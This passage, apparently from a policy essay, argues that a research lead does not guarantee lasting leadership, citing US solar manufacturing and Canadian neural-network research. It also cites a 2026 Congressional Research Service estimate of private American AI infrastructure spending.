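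A research lead does not guarantee long-term leadership either. The United States lost solar manufacturing after inventing the cell, and Canada lost the commercial benefits of its work on neural networks. The countries that gained had invested heavily, through the state or private companies, in the steps that follow research. American companies are now investing this way in AI. According to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the largest of them spent more than four times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone as China's whole shipbuilding programme cost, and most of that money was private.
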